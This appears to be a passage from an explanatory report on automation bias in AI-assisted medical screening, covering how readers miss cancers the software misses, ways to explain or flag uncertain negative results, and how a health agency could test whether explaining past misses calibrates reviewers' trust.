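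Experience may protect readers better against false alarms than against misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in the brain. When the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the affected scans as unremarkable, down from 63%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The readers in the British study were also experienced, but with AI they missed cancers they had found without it.

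Experience did not fully protect readers against wrong ratings either. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), even very experienced readers were little more than half as accurate when a supposed AI's suggestion was wrong as when it was right. Moderately experienced readers rated 81.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong. Readers saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

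The suggestions in that experiment were BI-RADS categories, so a wrong one could be too high or too low. Inexperienced readers followed the suggestions that were too high significantly more than the other two groups did. A suggestion that is too low is more like a missed case, but it still gives the reader a rating to disagree with, while a blank result gives them none.

#### Correcting a first reader's mistakes

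A second reader who checks a first opinion could guard against misses. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested this with an AI as the first reader. Four radiologists each reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first opinion came from an AI for a random half of the cases and from one of five other radiologists for the rest. All first opinions appeared as plain boxes, and the second reader learned who had made them in only half of the cases.

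Second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a wrong first opinion came from the AI rather than a person. They had first received a page on the AI's performance and common failures, which may have encouraged them to question it. They also corrected more errors when they knew who had read first. These results seem to conflict with an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

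However, the extra scrutiny of the AI mostly concerned its false alarms. How often second readers rejected a false alarm depended on what they saw at the mark. They rejected 63% of the AI's marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, which are easy to recognise, but only 21% of its marks on harmless masses.

When a first reader missed a cancer, the second reader had no flag to examine. Across AI and human first readers, second readers found 20 of the 52 missed cancers (38%) and rejected 193 of the 394 false alarms (49%). The study does not report AI and human misses separately, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a person did, which implies that about 28 of the 45 cancers missed in the end were in the half that the AI read first. The AI had flagged 13 of those, but the second reader dismissed them. That leaves about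 15 AI misses that second readers repeated, compared with about 17 human misses. The AI and the human first readers had nearly the same sensitivity, so second readers were probably no better at catching the AI's misses than their colleagues'.

Some of the repeated misses may have been cancers that nobody would have found. The second readers never read the same images without a first opinion, so it is unknown whether they would have caught these cancers on their own.

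### What it would take to explain an absence

A reader could check a negative result more easily if the software showed what the result was based on. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) worked out what such an explanation would have to contain, using the example of software that labels brain scans "tumor" or "no tumor".

They define an explanation as a smallest possible set of pixels, with the values those pixels have in the patient's scan, that meets two conditions:

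1. Sufficiency: if these pixels keep their values while the rest of the image varies, the output is still "no tumor" with a probability of at least β.
2. Necessity: in at least a share α of the images with these values and this output, some minimal change that involves at least one of these pixels would turn the output into "tumor".

Rare diseases make the sufficiency condition too easy to meet. In the invented programme, the software leaves almost 90% of people unflagged. If β were 0.85, a single pixel in the corner of the image could be "sufficient", because the output would usually be negative whatever that pixel's value. Chockler and Halpern therefore calculate the probabilities only for patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and set α and β very close to 1. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites, with values that make a tumour there improbable.

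Suppose the software labels 60% of the scans of such patients "no tumor". Keeping one region, A, as it is in this patient's scan raises that to 80%. Adding region B raises it to 92%, and adding C raises it to 98%. The explanation needs all three regions if β is 0.97, but only A and B if β is 0.90. A radiologist who sees a lesion in region B can reject the result, much as she could reject a box drawn around healthy tissue. She still has to search the rest of the scan, because the software may be wrong about a region that the explanation leaves out.

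An expert would defend the same conclusion to a colleague in a similar way, by pointing to the most suspicious places and saying why each is harmless. A Grad-CAM map for "no cancer", by contrast, colours the regions that counted towards a healthy result but does not show whether they are enough to rule out disease.

Chockler and Halpern offer a definition but no working program. Exact explanations take too long to compute, so existing tools rank the pixels by importance and build an approximate explanation from the top of the list. There is no obvious ranking for an absence, because a tumour could be anywhere in the brain. Chockler and Halpern suggest a simpler alternative for cases where doctors know the minimum size of a tumour. The software would show a net of pixels that cannot belong to a tumour, spaced so closely that no tumour could fit between them. The net would cover the whole brain,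 but a reader would find a thousand scattered points harder to check than three regions.

#### Maps of where the software looked

Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, tried a more practical method on software that finds lumps (nodules) in ultrasound images of the thyroid. The software first proposes a few hundred boxes that might contain a nodule, then selects the ones that seem to. The seven established explanation methods they tested, including LIME and Grad-CAM, needed a box in the final output, so they could not explain an image in which the software had found no nodule.

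The researchers used the proposals from the first stage instead. Their density map shows how many proposed boxes cover each pixel, with the highest counts in red. A related method plots the centres of the boxes and smooths them into a contour map.

For a missed nodule, such a map could show which stage failed. Boxes concentrated on the nodule would mean that the first stage found it and the second stage rejected it, while no boxes there would mean that the first stage overlooked it. Nguyen and colleagues show an example in which the red areas lie around the border of the image, and they conclude that the software did not focus on anything inside.

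An auditor would learn something from that, but a doctor reading the scan live would not, because the maps showed the same pattern for images with no nodule. Nguyen and colleagues also surveyed 16 people, three of them radiologists, about how well they understood the explanations. Only one of the seven questions concerned a missed nodule, and it showed the right answer alongside the maps, so the survey could not test whether the maps help anyone notice a miss.

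### Flagging uncertain negatives

Software can instead show how uncertain it is about a negative result. According to ITN (2023), Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output to guard against automation bias, but his team's experiment did not test this.

*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) uses a hypothetical example to show how a label alone can hide risk. Of 1,000 mammograms with the same AI output, about 700 belong in BI-RADS category 3, "probably benign", and include 7 cancers. The other 300 belong in the more suspicious category 4A and include 18. If the AI reports only the most likely category, all 1,000 women are labeled "probably benign", which should mean a cancer risk of no more than about 2%. Their actual risk is 2.5%, and most of the cancers are among the 300 women who are mislabeled.

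A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. If *p* is the predicted probability of disease, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is 1 when *p* is 50% and falls towards 0 as *p* approaches 0% or 100%. *BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information* (2025), which converts entropy into BI-RADS categories, calculates an entropy of 0.47 when *p* is 10%.

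#### Three zones for mammograms

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an uncertainty framework that a team at Massachusetts General Hospital presented at a radiology conference in late 2026. The framework has three zones. The AI's positive results are reliable in the rule-in zone, and its negative results are reliable in the rule-out zone. Under the framework, radiologists should rely on their own judgement in the uncertain zone.

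| | Unaided | Standard AI | AI with the three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Share of negative results that were correct | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

(The article's summary gives the sensitivity with the framework as 93%.) Specificity did not differ significantly. These gains are large and mean fewer missed cancers. But a third of the women whom unaided readers cleared had cancer, so the test set must have contained a far higher share of cancers than any screening programme would. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger studies in more varied screening populations. Hall does not report how many cancers fell in the rule-out zone. That figure matters most for misses, because the framework encourages radiologists to accept the wrong result in those cases.

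#### A missed cancer scored as certain

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes such a case. In a Dutch study led by Sarah Verboom, researchers simulated dividing the work between AI and radiologists on 41,469 past mammograms, using half to set the thresholds and half for testing. The AI decided alone whether to recall the woman when it was certain, and two radiologists read the mammogram when it was not. The AI decided 38% of cases, and the combined approach found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading.

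The press release shows three cancers that the AI alone would have missed.

| Woman's age | AI's cancer score (out of 100) | Uncertainty | What the hybrid strategy would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 44 | 0.98 | Sent the mammogram to radiologists |
| 67 | 40 | 0.86 | Sent the mammogram to radiologists |
| 52 | 30 | 0.57 | Cleared her without a radiologist |

(The uncertainties come from the entropy of a score for the most suspicious region, so they do not match the formula applied to the scores in the table.)

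The 52-year-old had an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, visible as specks of calcium. One radiologist rated her mammogram normal and the other rated it suspicious, and the service recalled her after a further review. According to the release, hers was the only cancer detected at screening that the hybrid strategy would have missed.

The AI was certain and wrong more than once. On the mammograms it was certain about, its sensitivity was 85.4%. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that about 77 of those women had cancer and that the AI would have missed about 11 of them. Double reading, with a sensitivity of 88.9%, missed about nine in the same group, so radiologists had probably also missed nearly all of the cancers that the AI confidently missed. The strategy therefore missed few cancers that ordinary practice would have found, but the uncertainty score did not help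 find the cancers that both missed.

People can still miss cancers in the uncertain cases passed to them. Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that, according to Verboom, radiologists also made more mistakes on the mammograms the AI was uncertain about. The AI was uncertain about 62% of the mammograms. Its uncertainty can be used to divide the work between the AI and radiologists, but a warning on most results would not make a reader much more alert to any one of them.

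### Which misses an uncertainty flag can catch

For scores below 0.50, entropy falls as the score falls. Ranking unflagged patients in this range by entropy therefore gives the same order as ranking them by score, and provides no more information about which of them were missed than the margin does. With a threshold of 0.60, a missed patient who scored 0.57 has an entropy of 0.99 and would get a warning. A missed patient who scored 0.08 has an entropy of 0.40, the same as every healthy person with that score.

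Other measures of uncertainty can catch some of the misses that entropy leaves out, depending on the cause.

| Why the software missed the case | Would a flag catch it? |
|---|---|
| The score fell just short of the threshold | Yes, even with entropy alone |
| The result depends on chance in training | Often, if the supplier runs several trained copies and reports when they disagree |
| The case is unlike the training data | Sometimes, if the software measures that distance |
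| The sign is faint or masked, so the case looks healthy to the software | Usually not, because the score is low and many healthy people resemble the patient |
| The disease is not in the data the software received | No, because the software scores what it received |

In the brain-scan census described earlier, disagreement between copies of the model could have exposed only about 18 of the roughly 100 tumours missed at the start.

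Labelling some negative results "uncertain" also changes the meaning of the rest. Suppose the invented programme labels the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged people "uncertain" and the other 7,965 "reliable negative", and each group contains five of the ten missed people. Only about one in 1,600 people in the "reliable" group has the disease, so that label is accurate on average. But a reader who already searches less when the AI marks nothing may search even less when it labels the result reliable. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often readers detect the cancers in the "reliable" group with and without the label.

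## Measuring whether explanations calibrated staff trust

A similar comparison would show whether explaining past misses helps. It needs only old cases whose outcomes are now known, so a hospital or public-health agency could run it with its own reviewers and archive.

### A test with two groups of reviewers

The agency takes a batch of misses it has already investigated and randomly divides its reviewers into two groups. One group reads an explanation of each miss. The other reads only a table of how often the system missed people in each patient group. Both groups then judge new cases from the same version of the system, including some it missed. Neither group gets explanations for the new cases, because the test is meant to measure what reviewers learned from the old ones.

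For each new case, the reviewer:

1. reads the patient's record and writes down her own opinion;
2. sees the system's output, and either accepts it or asks for a retest;
3. estimates the chance that the output is wrong.

The first step matters because seeing the system's answer can keep reviewers from considering other possibilities. In the opinion article *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) argue that two people can report equal trust in an AI but rely on it differently because only one of them has thought of alternatives. Karraz and Shahin warn that asking reviewers for a first opinion only when the system flags a patient does nothing about the cases it misses, so reviewers should give one for every patient.

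In the invented programme, a reviewer would need to read about 18,000 unflagged results to find 20 misses. The agency will therefore have to add misses, perhaps enough to make up half of the unflagged cases. That may make reviewers more suspicious than they are at work, but it affects both groups, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than either group's own figures.

### Why the second group reads error rates

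If the second group read nothing, the first group would differ from it in two ways, by knowing that the system had missed people and by knowing why. In Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments, seeing errors lowered trust and learning a reason for them restored it, so the two effects could partly cancel out. With a table of error rates, the second group learns that the system misses people but not why it missed each one. A sensible agency would also hand out such a table if it had no explanations, and the table costs much less than they do.

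Error rates alone can change how people use an AI. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave 225 online workers one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, and some saw only a simulated AI's answers. Others also saw a short note whenever an item belonged to a group on which the AI did badly, such as two similar woodpeckers. The note gave the AI's accuracy or error rate for that group.

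In two of the three tasks, workers who saw the notes were significantly more accurate than those working alone, while workers who saw only the AI's answers were not. In the woodpecker task, the AI's answers alone made people less accurate than having no AI, and adding the notes removed that loss. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between people with and without the notes. The evidence is modest, because with about 25 people in each group, the notes did not significantly improve overall accuracy over the AI's answers alone in any task, but explanations that work no better than a one-line note are still hard to justify.

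For a fair comparison, the table must also include any causes of misses that an audit has already found. Suppose the agency's table covers only age and sex, while the explanations mention the drug that hides a key symptom. The explanation group will probably do better, but only because the table omits the drug. If the table includes it, the explanations have to add something more, such as which of the 500 people on the drug to worry about. Explanations could also help with causes that no table covers, so the new cases should include some misses with such causes.

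### What to measure

Measuring calibration relies mainly on two percentages, the share of correct outputs that reviewers accept and the share of wrong outputs that they accept. The gap between them shows how well reviewers distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones. The gap is zero for a reviewer who accepts everything or rejects everything.

The agency should calculate these measures separately for flagged and unflagged patients. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* makes the same distinction for airport security staff, measuring how often they agree with a detection aid when it reports a dangerous object and when it reports none. Only the second rate concerns misses, and an average of the two could hide it.

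Reviewers should also predict the system's reliability for each kind of case. The agency can then compare these predictions with the actual error rates, which in the invented programme are far higher for people on the drug than for everyone else. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) used a simpler version of this measure, asking lay users of a skin-cancer AI to estimate its accuracy as well as rate their trust. The agency can also use the case-by-case estimates from step 3 to calculate a failure-detection AUROC for each reviewer.

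### An invented result

Suppose the test produces these figures for unflagged patients.

| | Read error rates | Read explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 50% | 65% |
| Gap | 30 points | 25 points |

The explanation group accepts more outputs of both kinds, and the gap is smaller.

It would be easy to conclude that the explanations made reviewers worse at telling right from wrong. That goes too far. Acceptance of right outputs can't rise above 100%, so the gap tends to shrink when people who already accept most results become more lenient. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed to study how people pick signals out of noise, separates the two effects. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice with two quantities:

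$$d' = z(R) - z(W), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(R) + z(W)\,].$$

Here *R* and *W* are the shares of right and wrong outputs that people accept, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A higher *d′* means people distinguish right outputs from wrong ones better. A lower *c* means they accept more outputs, both right and wrong.

Reviewers who read error rates had a *d′* of 0.84 and a *c* of −0.42, while those who read explanations had a *d′* of 0.90 and a *c* of −0.83. The explanations hardly changed reviewers' ability to spot errors, but made them much more willing to accept outputs. If reviewers in the first group had only lowered their threshold for accepting outputs until they accepted 90% of the right ones, they would have accepted about 67% of the wrong ones, close to the 65% in the table.

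The gap is easier to turn into numbers of patients, while *d′* depends on an assumption about bell curves that may not hold, so it makes sense to report both. However, *z* is infinite when someone accepts all or none of the outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction for this, adding a half to the number accepted and one to the total. A reviewer who accepts none of ten wrong outputs then has a rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%.

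Berger and colleagues give an idea of realistic values. They pooled ten data sets of decisions from medicine and other fields, and looked at cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of only 14 points. Four of the data sets included explanations, in 16 variations, and the explanations had no consistent effect on *d′* or *c*.

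### Published measures of appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people rely on AI appropriately, and finds little agreement on how to measure this. Many used rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. Others counted how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, which doesn't show whether the AI was right. Twenty of the experiments tested novices.

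Ten studies used a pair of ratios that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas, which in words are:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong}}$$

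Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) have the advantage of measuring the AI's influence. A reviewer who would have called a patient healthy anyway has not relied on the AI by agreeing with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first answer already matches the AI's.

For missed cases, this advantage becomes a weakness, because RSR leaves out the misses that the reviewer also overlooked at first. Suppose a reviewer reads 20 cases that the system missed. She overlooks the disease in 12 at first and accepts the system's output. In the other eight she suspects the disease, and she keeps to her opinion in six. Her RSR is 6 out of 8, or 75%, even though she has accepted 14 of the 20 misses. Explanations of earlier misses ought to help most with the 12 that RSR leaves out. The agency can calculate RAIR and RSR from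 the first opinions, but it shouldn't use them as the main result.

A single overall score can rise even when people get no better at correcting the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people corrected about the same share of the AI's errors with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Explanations made people follow the AI a little more whether it was right or wrong, which is enough to raise the score when the AI is usually right.

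#### Judging the decision rather than the outcome

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the standard of "accept when right, reject when wrong". A reviewer who accepts a negative result for someone with a 1 in 4,200 chance of disease has made a reasonable decision, even if that person turns out to be ill. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

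In the invented programme, suppose 500 retests is the right number, and the best choice is the 500 people on the drug, eight of whom have the disease. A reviewer who retests only 250 of them finds four cases on average. She chose the right kind of patient but too few of them, so her shortfall is all reliance loss, and she needs encouragement to retest more. Another reviewer retests the right number but picks them at random from the unflagged people, and finds 0.56 cases on average. Her shortfall is all discrimination loss, and she needs to know about the drug.

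Guo and colleagues' objection is sound, but their method requires the agency to assign a value to every outcome and work out what an ideal reviewer could have known. For most agencies, the two acceptance rates and the predictions for each kind of case are a workable substitute.

#### An experiment in which explanations passed

Explanations can sometimes improve acceptance of both kinds of output. In Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 80 people answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test with an AI that was right 60% of the time. With the AI's answer alone, they agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations from a language model, the figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. (The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, so one of the two is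 probably a copying mistake.)

The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles. In one experiment, explanations raised people's confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. Explanations may have worked better for written arguments because a reader can check the logic step by step. Reviewers of missed cases can check some causes this way, such as a drug on a medication list, but not a faint shadow.

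### What a trust questionnaire adds

A questionnaire costs much less than any of these methods. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a 12-item trust scale, validated for current AI, and a three-item version. Scores on both change when researchers make a system more or less trustworthy. But a score doesn't show whether that level of trust is justified.

Trust scores also predict behaviour only weakly. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, trust correlated with following the AI's advice at 0.425, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation between people. Among 223 dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trust accounted for only 5.8%.

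The dermatologists who trusted the AI more switched to its right answers more often, but they also gave up their own right answers more often. This is the same pattern as in the invented result. (The paper reports that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variation in these two measures. Those figures appear to be correlations, and the other statistics imply about 6% and 4%.)

People can also report doubts and not act on them. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 68 clinicians, most of them nurses, 21 invented cases each. The clinicians reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. An agency that used only a trust questionnaire would have concluded that the clinicians had noticed the errors and that patients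 were safe.

The three-item scale is therefore worth giving at the end of the test, mainly to see whether its results differ from what reviewers did. Few medical studies allow that comparison. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* and found only five that measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together. Readers also need to check what "calibrated trust" means in each paper. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers measure it in largely the same way as appropriate reliance, often by how often people follow the AI.

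### How many readings the test needs

Suppose the agency hopes that explanations will cut acceptance of wrong outputs from 50% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong outputs that each group must read is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.5\times0.5+0.4\times0.6\,]}{(0.5-0.4)^2} \approx 385.$$

A reading is one reviewer's judgment of one case. The formula assumes that all readings are independent, but readings by the same reviewer are correlated, because some reviewers accept nearly everything and others are suspicious of most outputs. To correct for this, the agency has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of wrong outputs each reviewer judges and *ρ* is the correlation between two readings by the same reviewer. With 20 wrong outputs each and a correlation of 0.05, the total rises to about 750 readings,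 or 38 reviewers per group. With a correlation of 0.1, the agency needs 56 reviewers per group.

Giving each reviewer more cases doesn't solve this. At a correlation of 0.05, each group needs at least 20 reviewers, however many cases they read. A hospital with six reviewers will have to work with other hospitals. It can also ask everyone to judge some cases before they read anything and measure how much each person's judgments change, which accounts for some of the differences between people. The cases should also be varied, because if everyone reads the same 20 misses, two or three unusual ones could determine the result.

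Changes in the gap are even harder to detect. Detecting the rise from 50% to 65% in the invented result would take about 170 independent readings of wrong outputs per group. Confirming that the gap had shrunk from 30 points to 25 would take about 2,300 readings of right outputs and 2,300 of wrong ones per group. Most agencies should therefore choose acceptance of wrong outputs as the main measure before they start, and report the gap with its margin of error.

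### When more acceptance is worth it

Explanations that help with right outputs and do harm with wrong ones can still be worthwhile if the system is right often enough. If *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *g* is the gain when they are right, *l* is the loss when they are wrong, and an error of the second kind counts *w* times as much, the explanations come out ahead when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{w\,l}{g}.$$

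In the ChestAId experiment, boxes did 7.5 points better than example images when the AI's advice was right and 2.5 points worse when it was wrong. If errors count equally in both cases, boxes are the better choice once the AI is right more than 25% of the time. If an error made when the advice is wrong counts *w* times as much as one made when it is right, boxes are the better choice once the odds of the AI being right exceed *w*/3.

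| Weight on harm from wrong advice (*w*) | Boxes are better if the AI is right more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% of the time |
| 3 | 50% |
| 30 | 91% |
| 300 | 99% |

These thresholds are much less certain than they look, because the loss of 2.5 points was not statistically significant. If the true loss is 11 points, which is consistent with the data, the break-even at equal weights rises from 25% to 59%. If boxes actually help when the advice is wrong, they are better at any level of accuracy. An agency should use the formula from this example with its own figures.

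For the invented result, *g* is 10 points and *l* is 15, so the odds of an unflagged output being right must exceed 1.5*w*. Those odds are about 896 to 1 in the invented programme, so the explanations do more good than harm as long as one miss counts for less than about 600 unnecessary retests. Reviewers who read explanations would order about 900 fewer unnecessary retests than the other group and overlook 1.5 more people with the disease.

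### What to do with the result

Some misses are reasons to change the system, whatever the test shows about trust. The agency should reset a badly placed threshold, like the one for edema at Stanford, rather than ask reviewers to make up for it by being more suspicious.

The agency should also stop relying on negative results in any identifiable group where the misses are concentrated. In the invented programme, a rule of retesting all 500 people on the drug finds eight of the ten misses. Reviewers using their own judgement, at the acceptance rates in the table, would find fewer misses with more retests: five with about 1,800 if they had read error rates, and between three and four with about 900 if they had read explanations.

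The test applies to the misses that no such change can prevent. The table below compares reviewers who read explanations with those who read error rates.

| Result for the explanation group | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts fewer wrong outputs and about as many right ones | Reviewers learned which outputs to doubt | Keep the explanations, and repeat the test when the software changes |
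| Accepts more of both | The explanations reassured them | Drop the explanations and hand out error rates, unless the retests saved are worth the extra misses |
| Accepts fewer of both | A file full of errors made them suspicious of everything | Add correctly handled cases and error rates to the file, then test again |
| Predicts reliability better but accepts the same outputs | They know which outputs to doubt but can't or don't act on it | Look at workload, protocols and how hard it is to order a retest |
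| No difference, with a narrow margin of error | The explanations add nothing to the error rates | Drop them from staff briefings |
| No difference, with a wide margin of error | The test was too small | Combine results with other hospitals before deciding |

An agency that drops explanations from its briefings can still give them to the engineers and auditors who look for broken data feeds and missing inputs, because they can test a suspected cause on the software itself. If both groups of reviewers accept most of the misses in some kind of case, the agency should restrict the system's use for those cases, even if the explanations helped. For example, cutting acceptance of wrong outputs from 90% to 80% would still leave four out of five of the patients the system missed undiagnosed.
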